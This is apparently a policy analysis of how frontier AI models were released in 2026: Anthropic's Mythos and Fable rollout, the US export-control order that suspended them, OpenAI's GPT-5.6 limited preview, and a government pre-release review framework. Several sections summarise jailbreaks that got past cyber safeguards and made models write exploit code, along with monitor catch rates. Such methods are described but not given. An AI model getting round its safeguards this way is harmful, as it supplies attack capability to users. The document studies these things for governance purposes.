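| 7 April | No Mythos-class model | Mythos Preview, for about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | No Mythos-class model | Mythos Preview, for about 200 organisations |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5, at first through Glasswing |
| September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1, through programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences |
| 6 October | Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 with the usual safeguards | The same models with fewer blocks, and Mythos 5.1, in three tiers |

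Anthropic kept the two-version design after a US export-control order interrupted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Nusca (2026), in *Anthropic upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos to 5.1*, describes September's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as wide-release and limited-access versions of the same model. A bubbles.town user writes that Mythos 5.1 differed only in its more permissive safeguards, for people whose work was affected by the restrictions on cybersecurity and life sciences.

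In August Anthropic also announced, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, that Mythos 5 would work inside security products, which would share some of the restricted capability without sharing the model. The Next Web (2026) explained that a customer can have it scan a code repository and list flaws with suggested fixes, but can't ask it to write an exploit. A person has to approve every patch. This reaches many more defenders than vetting each one would, although a list of flaws in someone else's code could still help an attacker.

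Opus 5, released in July, and Opus 5.5, released in September, appear to have had no restricted period, though the evidence is indirect. On its page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest model in the restricted line, Anthropic limits the Mythos models to vetted organisations. It mentions Opus 5.5 only as a model on which security teams can apply for advanced cyber capabilities. Anthropic therefore restricts the version of Opus 5.5 with fewer safeguards, and ordinary customers don't have to wait for the standard one.

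On 6 October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into the Specialized Access tier of its expanded Cyber Verification Program. By then, Anthropic's staged rollout had largely become tiered access.

This makes Mythos Preview a weaker precedent for a norm of staged rollout than it first seemed. Anthropic voluntarily staged one release when it thought its safeguards weren't ready. Once it trusted them enough, it stopped making the public wait, much as Stein-Perlman's argument would predict. Other developers that copy Anthropic's current practice will offer separate versions to vetted users and may never hold a limited preview.

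## The export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with its cyber safeguards lifted, to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

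The order came after researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two sources familiar with Amazon who said that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites an Anthropic source who said that at 1 pm the next day the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and both models were offline by about 10 pm.

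Talks in Washington reached an impasse the following week. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 to resume for a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

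### How export law reached a hosted model

If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, US export rules treat the release as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, but an engineer in San Francisco on a temporary work visa does.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also impose a licence requirement on a single company through a private "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once and avoids the public consultation that a new rule would normally need. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

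Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a regulation about military-intelligence users in particular countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered people from every country. The other lets the government place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

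Neither ground settles whether using a hosted model counts as an export. A user who prompts Fable 5 receives an answer but not the model's weights or code. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

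The government could reply that access amounts to release, because a foreign rival can copy a model through distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the rules exempt object code (the form of a program that a machine runs) from the deemed-export provision, even though a determined engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

Rozenshtein was more willing to call the legal framework plausible, but he thought the order's legality depended on what the government was controlling. Model weights fit the law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. Controlling them would mainly have shut out Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem. Dangerous outputs such as attack code might also qualify as technology. To justify a ban on all foreign access, though, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't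 keep those outputs from foreign users, so the legal question depended on how serious Amazon's discovery was.

No court ruled on whether the order was legal. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reported that Legion, a legal-software company with Canadian developers, sued on 23 June. Legion dropped the case once access was restored, so the government can threaten to use the same power again without knowing whether it would survive a challenge.

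### Why a nationality rule shut out everyone

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Opening an account required little more than an email address and a registration form, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Checking location would not have solved the problem, because users can disguise their location with a VPN and the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Many people also used the models through their employers' software, where Anthropic might see only the company's account.

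The rule didn't fit the stated danger well either. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, and any American user could have passed the answers to someone abroad. Anthropic already prohibited access from China.

Mythos 5 also went offline, although only a small number of vetted partners had it. The limited preview therefore didn't protect the model from the order, but it made access easier to restore. In his letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick exempted the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Because the government approved whole organisations, nobody had to check each person's nationality. It couldn't easily list the public users of Fable 5 in the same way, and they waited until the controls ended.

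### Why the government acted

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, gave the fullest official explanation in a post on X. He said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

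Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much less alarming account. It says that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, and every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, offered some outside support. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask.

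Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that the testing centre CAISI was responsible for such assessments. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the revised safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That doesn't contradict Kessler, since strong safeguards might still be too weak for a model this capable. But he didn't point to any finding that would explain the order, and he confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed it.

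It is less certain what the government knew before the launch. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that US officials had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and met no objection. However, Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If both accounts are right, part of the government had objections that never reached Anthropic.

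The same report says that Project Glasswing had caused some of the distrust. The administration approved a list of 111 organisations that Anthropic wanted to give Mythos access, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecoms firm, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. Some press accounts identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any link with China.

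Unnamed sources also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking for Anthropic's help and used export controls as a last resort. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic says the company received no details and never refused to fix anything. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as refusing. Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was too narrow to justify a shutdown, and an official who wanted the model withdrawn that afternoon could reasonably have taken that as a refusal.

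The weakest claim is that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Semafor attributed this suspicion to unnamed sources and couldn't establish what evidence it was based on. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), a federal judge found that designation to be an unconstitutional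 abuse of power.

The motive matters for staged rollout because developers can learn little about how to release a model from an order driven by a grudge. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth weakened the administration's case by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, TechCentral reported. OpenAI had no feud with the administration comparable to Anthropic's, so a grudge can't explain that request. An official had already told Axios that any model at Mythos level or above would have to go through the government. The administration seems to have had a real concern about models this capable. Its dispute with Anthropic may have made officials quicker to distrust the company and to choose a harsh remedy, but nobody has produced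 direct evidence of that.

### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier to catch the technique described in Amazon's report, and says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic reported no change to the underlying model.

If Anthropic's tests were right, this change made the public version less useful and removed only abilities that attackers could get elsewhere. It fixed a weakness that an outsider had found, but only after the model's general release. Amazon was a Glasswing partner, so its researchers might have found the bypass earlier if Anthropic had first given partners the version with public safeguards.

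Anthropic also promised to let government partners test future models and their safeguards before broad release. This applies to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and set aside computing power for joint research. These commitments expand government testing but don't require a limited preview, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide without one.

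Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria: how much capability the user gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score very low on the first. It might score high on the last, since Anthropic said the bypass was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic hadn't yet explained how to combine the scores, so two parties could use the scale and still disagree about whether to withdraw a model.

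Mythos 5 returned on narrower terms than before. At the end of June, Anthropic had restored it only to approved US organisations and was still negotiating access for other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. In the 26 June letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the approved list at any time.

### What other developers could learn from it

One lesson of the order is to stage releases in advance with the government involved, because a sudden shutdown cuts off paying customers and, in Anthropic's case, threatened a planned stock-market listing. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the arrangement was a de facto licensing regime and predicted that companies would not defy the White House.

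Developers could also draw the opposite lesson, that cooperation doesn't help. Anthropic had held a nine-week limited preview of an earlier Mythos model, tested its safeguards with the government and, if its source is right, told officials its launch date without them objecting. It still lost both models within a day of the first complaint. Anthropic could not have completed the testing process in the executive order because the government hadn't yet set it up. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the episode could make developers less open with the government. A developer may withhold information that could give officials more reasons to intervene.

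The first lesson can hold even if staging protects a developer only partially. Suppose a forced shutdown would cost the developer 100 and has a 10% chance of happening, while a staged release costs 4 (all numbers are invented). If staging halves the risk, the expected total cost falls from 10 to 9, so staging is worth it. If staging only lowers the risk to 8%, the total rises to 12. The second lesson therefore holds only if officials act so unpredictably that cooperation barely reduces the risk.

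The record so far favours the first, because OpenAI went along with the government's request two weeks later and Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5. But the order gave developers a reason to get the government's agreement, not to stage releases. Officials faulted Anthropic for leaving a model up after they had asked it to take the model down, not for skipping a preview. If a norm is a practice that developers face consequences for breaking, the order is poor evidence that staged rollout is one, because the penalty fell on the developer that had done the most staging. The order gives developers no reason to delay a public launch if they expect officials to approve it immediately.

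## GPT-5.6 and the limited preview the US government asked for

On 24 June 2026, twelve days after the export-control order against Anthropic's models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the US government wanted the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI would give the model to a short list of trusted partners first and, he hoped, to everyone else a couple of weeks later. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The preview began on 26 June with about 20 customers and ended on 9 July, when OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available.

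The preview covered three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the cheapest and fastest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Luna scores below the older GPT-5.5 on the company's internal hacking challenges, so a restriction aimed only at new cyber capabilities could have left Luna out. It isn't clear whether officials asked OpenAI to limit all three or the company preferred to launch them together.

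### Who asked, and why

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release while the administration built the testing framework planned under Executive Order 14409. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also discussed the model with Altman on 24 June. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. He had imposed the controls on Anthropic, so OpenAI had good reason to take his concern seriously, even though the framework was supposed to be voluntary.

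OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic's models went offline, and had shown the officials what GPT-5.6 could do. The order therefore didn't prompt the discussions, though it may have been why OpenAI was willing to accept a restriction.

The government said little publicly about its reasons. On 26 June the White House said only that it was still working with AI companies on the challenges of scaling the technology, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). David Sacks, the administration adviser, had recently blamed Anthropic's Dario Amodei on a podcast for alarming Washington about Mythos in April, but granted that there was "some truth" in the alarm. The most direct account comes from Axios' unnamed source, who said officials wanted to be sure that companies had adequate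 safeguards for models this powerful.

Test results support the source's claim that GPT-5.6 was "Mythos-like". OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third of the output tokens. ExploitBench measures how far a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into an attack. Sol also completed The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, in 7 of 10 attempts, about as often as the newer version of Mythos Preview.

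The case for the restriction weakened on 1 July, when, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide. For the next eight days, anyone could use this Mythos-class model with its safeguards on, while only chosen customers could use GPT-5.6. Officials might have defended the difference by saying that CAISI had already tested Fable 5's safeguards and was still working on GPT-5.6's, but they didn't do so publicly.

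### How customers got access

OpenAI invited organisations that already had an account representative at the company. There was no application form or waiting list for anyone else, according to OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. Participants could use the models through the API, the coding tool Codex, or both, but not in ChatGPT. Organisations that had completed enrolment might still have to wait for further review.

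Members of Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for vetted security workers, were not automatically included in the GPT-5.6 preview. In Project Glasswing, by contrast, Anthropic picked partners because they defended important software. The preview was badly designed for giving defenders a head start, and 13 days would have been too short anyway.

Accounts differ on the government's part in choosing customers. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), said only that the partners' participation had been "shared with the government". ABC News reported that the administration had approved the customers. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*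 (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) also reported that the government had to clear customers, but it relayed OpenAI's description that the company shared names and the government gave feedback.

These accounts could all describe the same events. For example, if OpenAI sent officials 25 names and dropped the five they objected to, Altman could fairly call this approval, and OpenAI could fairly say it had shared the names. The accounts would conflict only if OpenAI had wanted to admit a customer over the government's objection, and nobody has reported that it tried. Altman's version seems the most informative because he was speaking to staff and had less need to be diplomatic, although he may also have wanted to show that the delay wasn't his idea.

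OpenAI didn't name the customers. Geo News' *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026) described them as US-based. OpenAI opened the preview to partners in other countries only on 7 July, two days before the public launch. Without the names or any published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the government was screening for security risks or favouring companies it liked. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics worry a system without criteria or a right of appeal invites that kind of discrimination. One critic, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos.

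### How dangerous OpenAI thought the model was

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

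OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and below Critical in both. To rule out Critical in cybersecurity, it had Sol spend several days at a time looking for flaws in widely used software, including the browsers Chromium and Firefox. Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but never a complete working exploit. The security company Irregular gave Sol 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products. Sol solved 19, but none of the nine hardest. GPT-5.5 had solved 11 of 205.

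GPT-5.6 didn't move into a higher risk category under OpenAI's own rules, because GPT-5.5 was already rated High. Anthropic had similarly restricted Mythos Preview even though its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require it to. Both companies' thresholds seem too coarse for deciding when to stage a release, since a model can become much more useful to attackers without crossing one.

In its 26 June announcement, OpenAI attributed the preview to the government but also presented it partly as its own precaution. It justified what it called a phased release by saying that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and that Sol was a large step up in capability.

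### What changed in 13 days

OpenAI published one system card when the preview began and another when it ended, which makes it possible to compare them.

| | 26 June | 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's risk ratings | High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry | The same |
| What OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for | The preview period | General availability |
| Share of high-risk cyber cases that OpenAI's monitoring caught in its own test | 81.6% | 80.6% |
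| AI Security Institute's attempts to break the safeguards | No results | Universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round |

The last row is the most important. The institute often needed only hours to develop a universal jailbreak, and the jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. Its testers could see the exact policy wording and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, which would help them work faster than a real attacker. OpenAI said it had worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak by launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

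OpenAI didn't date these rounds of testing, but its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) doesn't mention them, which suggests that at least some took place during the preview. If so, this is the best example so far of a restricted period in which testers found specific failures and the developer fixed them before general availability.

Four private red-teaming organisations were also attacking the safeguards. They got access on 3 June, 23 days before the preview and 36 days before the public launch. OpenAI said that by launch it had dealt with everything they found. Before the preview, it had also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found initially worked on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and further protections cut that to zero before any partner got the model.

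In the July card, OpenAI wrote that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. This claim is new, and OpenAI called its approach "more conservative", so it may have tightened the safeguards during the preview. But the comparison is with older models, not the version that partners used in June. The monitoring test result in the table barely changed, and if anything got slightly worse.

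OpenAI had said the preview would show whether legitimate users could work normally despite the safeguards. By 9 July it had added an option in ChatGPT and Codex to retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model, which should help when the safeguards block a legitimate request. It didn't credit this or any other change to the 20 customers in the preview.

CAISI ran its own tests. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the government had given OpenAI its approval after additional testing and meetings, and that OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. OpenAI's July card contains none of CAISI's findings, so the public can't tell whether CAISI found a problem, or what result would have persuaded officials to keep the restriction. OpenAI launched almost exactly when Altman, in June, had hoped it would, which suggests that officials found nothing serious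 enough to change the plan.

Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* noted that OpenAI didn't have to wait the 30 days mentioned in the executive order. The comparison makes the process look faster than it was, because the order's 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, and OpenAI's 13-day wait began at that point. Officials had seen the model's capabilities by then.

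### Testing versus choosing customers

OpenAI objected mainly that this process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step and said it wanted a repeatable process for future releases. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that Altman said on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

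The preview mostly supports his distinction. The useful findings came from professional testers, who would have had the same access if OpenAI had instead delayed the launch by two weeks. Early access made the delay less of a burden for the 20 customers who received it, but there is no sign that it made the model safer.

The government also had an argument for limiting access. If skilled testers could break the safeguards within hours, it mattered who could use the model while OpenAI repaired them. Officials may also know things about a customer that OpenAI cannot find out, such as ties to a foreign intelligence service. That would justify letting the government object to particular customers, but it doesn't explain why the list had to be so short. The institute also expected to find more jailbreaks after 9 July, when anyone could try to break the safeguards.

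Altman's objection also applies to the executive order, which provides for developers and the government to choose trusted partners together. OpenAI was helping to develop that framework while objecting to this part of it.

*OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) describes GPT-5.6 as the first US frontier model cleared through a government access process. A White House official had already rejected that description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". The statement is correct about the order, but it is hard to reconcile with Altman's account of officials approving customers one at a time. A company that had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline would also hesitate to test whether it was free to refuse.

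### Evidence for a norm

The first test is whether most frontier developers stage their releases. GPT-5.6 provides a second example, from OpenAI, within three months of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It is weaker evidence than Mythos Preview because Altman told staff that a limited preview was not OpenAI's preferred long-term approach to releases.

The second test is whether a developer suffers for breaking the practice. OpenAI called the preview "the strongest path to broader availability", which implies that it expected a worse delay if it refused. This gave it a real incentive to comply, but the threat came from the government. In Bicchieri's terms, OpenAI showed no sign of believing that other developers thought it ought to stage the release, and most public criticism was about the restriction.

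The GPT-5.6 preview can't pass the third test, that developers stage releases without an official request, because the US government asked for it. It does show that two White House offices and a call with the Commerce Secretary were enough to produce a staged rollout without any binding rule. Whether the practice would outlast such requests depends on how seriously OpenAI took its stated reason, that benchmarks miss some of the ways people could misuse a more capable model. That reason would apply at least as strongly to OpenAI's next big advance, even without a government request.

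## The US framework for reviewing models before release

When OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, the US government had no settled procedure for reviewing a model before its release. President Trump had asked for one on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, and officials had until 1 August to design it. They met the deadline but kept the procedure private. The public order is therefore the best guide to how the process is meant to work.

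### What the order asks for

Section 3 of the order puts three departments in charge. They are the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). The White House text describes a process with four steps:

1. Officials build a classified benchmark that measures how capable AI models are at cyberattack and defence, and set a threshold on it.
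2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on is above the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. A model above the threshold becomes a covered frontier model.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
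4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can help protect critical infrastructure.

Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning why.

The section ends by disclaiming mandatory licensing. A more routine clause at the end of the order denies everyone any right they could enforce in court against the government. If officials took 45 days to review a model, the developer couldn't sue under the order to hold them to 30.

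Another part of the order directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. The fourth step therefore resembles Project Glasswing more closely than it resembles the GPT-5.6 preview.

### Why 30 days is not the limit

The order sets no limit on how long trusted partners can have "early" access to a model before everyone else gets it. News reports often described the order as a 30-day review before public release, but Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that this is a misreading.

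The table shows two cases, both assuming that officials use all 30 days. In the first, the limited preview then lasts 13 days, as it did for GPT-5.6. In the second, it lasts 63 days, the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5.

| Stage | Limit in the order | Short preview | Long preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA decides whether the model is covered | None | Before day 0 | Before day 0 |
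| Government gets access | None | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Trusted partners get access | Up to 30 days after the government | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| General availability | None | Day 43 | Day 93 |

According to press coverage that Just Security cites, officials first planned a 90-day period and cut it to 30 to win over the industry. In the second case, the public would still wait slightly longer than 90 days. The developer and the government might also decide never to release the model widely, a decision Anthropic made alone for Mythos Preview.

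The start of the period is vague too. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wrote that the GPT-5.6 case had left undefined when the period starts, what would justify extending it, and what happens when it ends. The order does not provide for her proposal that a developer be free to release its model once the period expires, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why.

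### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the administration wouldn't disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day officials went through it with several companies. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia among them, and the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* adds Microsoft. The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

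Data Privacy and Security Insider relays a report that the Office of the National Cyber Director sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which returned joint edits. The three companies are therefore less likely to find anything in it intolerable. The leading developers have also now negotiated common release rules with each other and the government, which is more coordination than they managed over GPT-2.

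Most of what is publicly known about the framework's contents comes from people who described the meetings to Axios. They said the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and excludes open models. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". If the account is accurate, the framework may be broader than the order in the risks it covers, because the order's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, while "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons. But it would be narrower in excluding open-weight models, which the order doesn't exempt. Those are the only models a developer can't withdraw if a review missed something.

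The August briefings generally left out smaller developers and companies working on open models, according to a Semafor report cited in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Several senators wrote to ask for basic information about the framework, and then in September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the text. The White House had still not published it as of 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

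Conner's open questions include whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which the order doesn't address. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards, which OpenAI then worked to block before general availability. A rule that kept foreign testers out until after release would prevent the kind of testing that has most visibly improved a model. OpenAI gave the institute access before the framework existed, so that case doesn't show what the framework allows.

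### The argument that this is licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case for the title's claim. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together did. Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, and ten days later his administration forced Anthropic's models offline. Conner thinks every developer now treats a government request as a demand as a result, and he cites OpenAI's wait for approval of GPT-5.6 as an example.

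Dean Ball, the former administration adviser, had been making a similar argument since June. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, describes the order as "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". It also objects that nobody, not even the administration, knows what a company has to do to get the licence.

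Conner worries most about favouritism. Without public criteria, he writes, officials could give one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the other, or hold up one company's release while letting through one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Both cases are hypothetical, and he offers no evidence that either has happened. He also accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to give it temporary power to do so, subject to disclosure and court review.

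### The reply that it is voluntary

Administration officials have repeatedly stressed that companies decide when and how to release their models, according to *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer. On 29 September the vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

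Just Security argues that the president couldn't have created a mandatory permit system by order even if he had wanted to. He would have needed a new law from Congress or an existing statute, and the order doesn't cite one. Courts would quickly block a permit requirement that lacked even an arguable basis in statute. De Mooy agrees that the government can't force companies to hand over their models without invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats mandatory testing as something for Congress to consider, and warns that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

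I think the legal reply is correct but doesn't answer Conner's point. Officials couldn't punish a developer just for skipping the review, but export law gave them a separate way to shut a model down, and no court has ruled on whether they used it lawfully. A company deciding whether to decline the review has to consider that threat, regardless of what the order disclaims.

Just Security offers another explanation for why companies cooperate, one that depends little on fear. A developer that helps write the rules can shape them to suit itself, borrow some of the government's authority, and make life harder for smaller competitors. On the day Trump signed the order, for example, OpenAI published its own proposals for governing frontier AI, and one of its executives told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. OpenAI later objected to the government choosing its customers,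 but evidently not to review in general. On this account, "voluntary" is accurate for the large companies, and the people with a grievance are those who had no part in writing the rules.

### What happened after July

One would expect developers under a licensing system to seek approval for each major release and to face consequences for releasing without it. If the framework were truly voluntary, some developer would probably decline review eventually and face no consequences.

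No developer has publicly declined to take part, but this doesn't show why companies participate. They might do so because they are frightened, or because they helped write the rules and like them. A refusal might also stay private, since the government doesn't announce which models the NSA has designated and a developer has little reason to publicize that it turned officials down.

It is also hard to say which releases went through the framework, because there is no public record of which models officials have reviewed, how long the reviews took or what officials decided. The licensing argument rests mostly on Anthropic's suspension and the GPT-5.6 preview, which both came before August, while officials were still improvising. Anthropic released several models between July and September, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, and probably submitted some of them to the government first, given the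 promise it made when Fable 5 returned.

The timing weakens the strongest version of the licensing claim. Officials ended the restrictions on GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 within three weeks, and Opus 5 seems to have reached the public with no restricted period. A licensing authority that wanted to control the market would presumably have acted more slowly and visibly. "De facto licensing" seems a fair description of June and early July, when two companies needed official agreement before the public could use their best models. For the months since, the evidence is too thin to support either label. Settling the question would require a case in which a developer released a clearly covered model without review and officials responded.

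### Who does the testing

The NSA decides which models are covered, but much of the practical testing has come from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Section 3 doesn't name the centre, and gives its parent institute, NIST, only a consulting role. The centre's access to models depends on agreements that, as Tech Jack Solutions notes, a developer could decline to renew. According to the Congressional Research Service, the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI let NIST examine major new models before and after release, but didn't provide for publishing the results. By May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements. Meta and Nvidia attended the August meeting on the framework but are not among those five companies.

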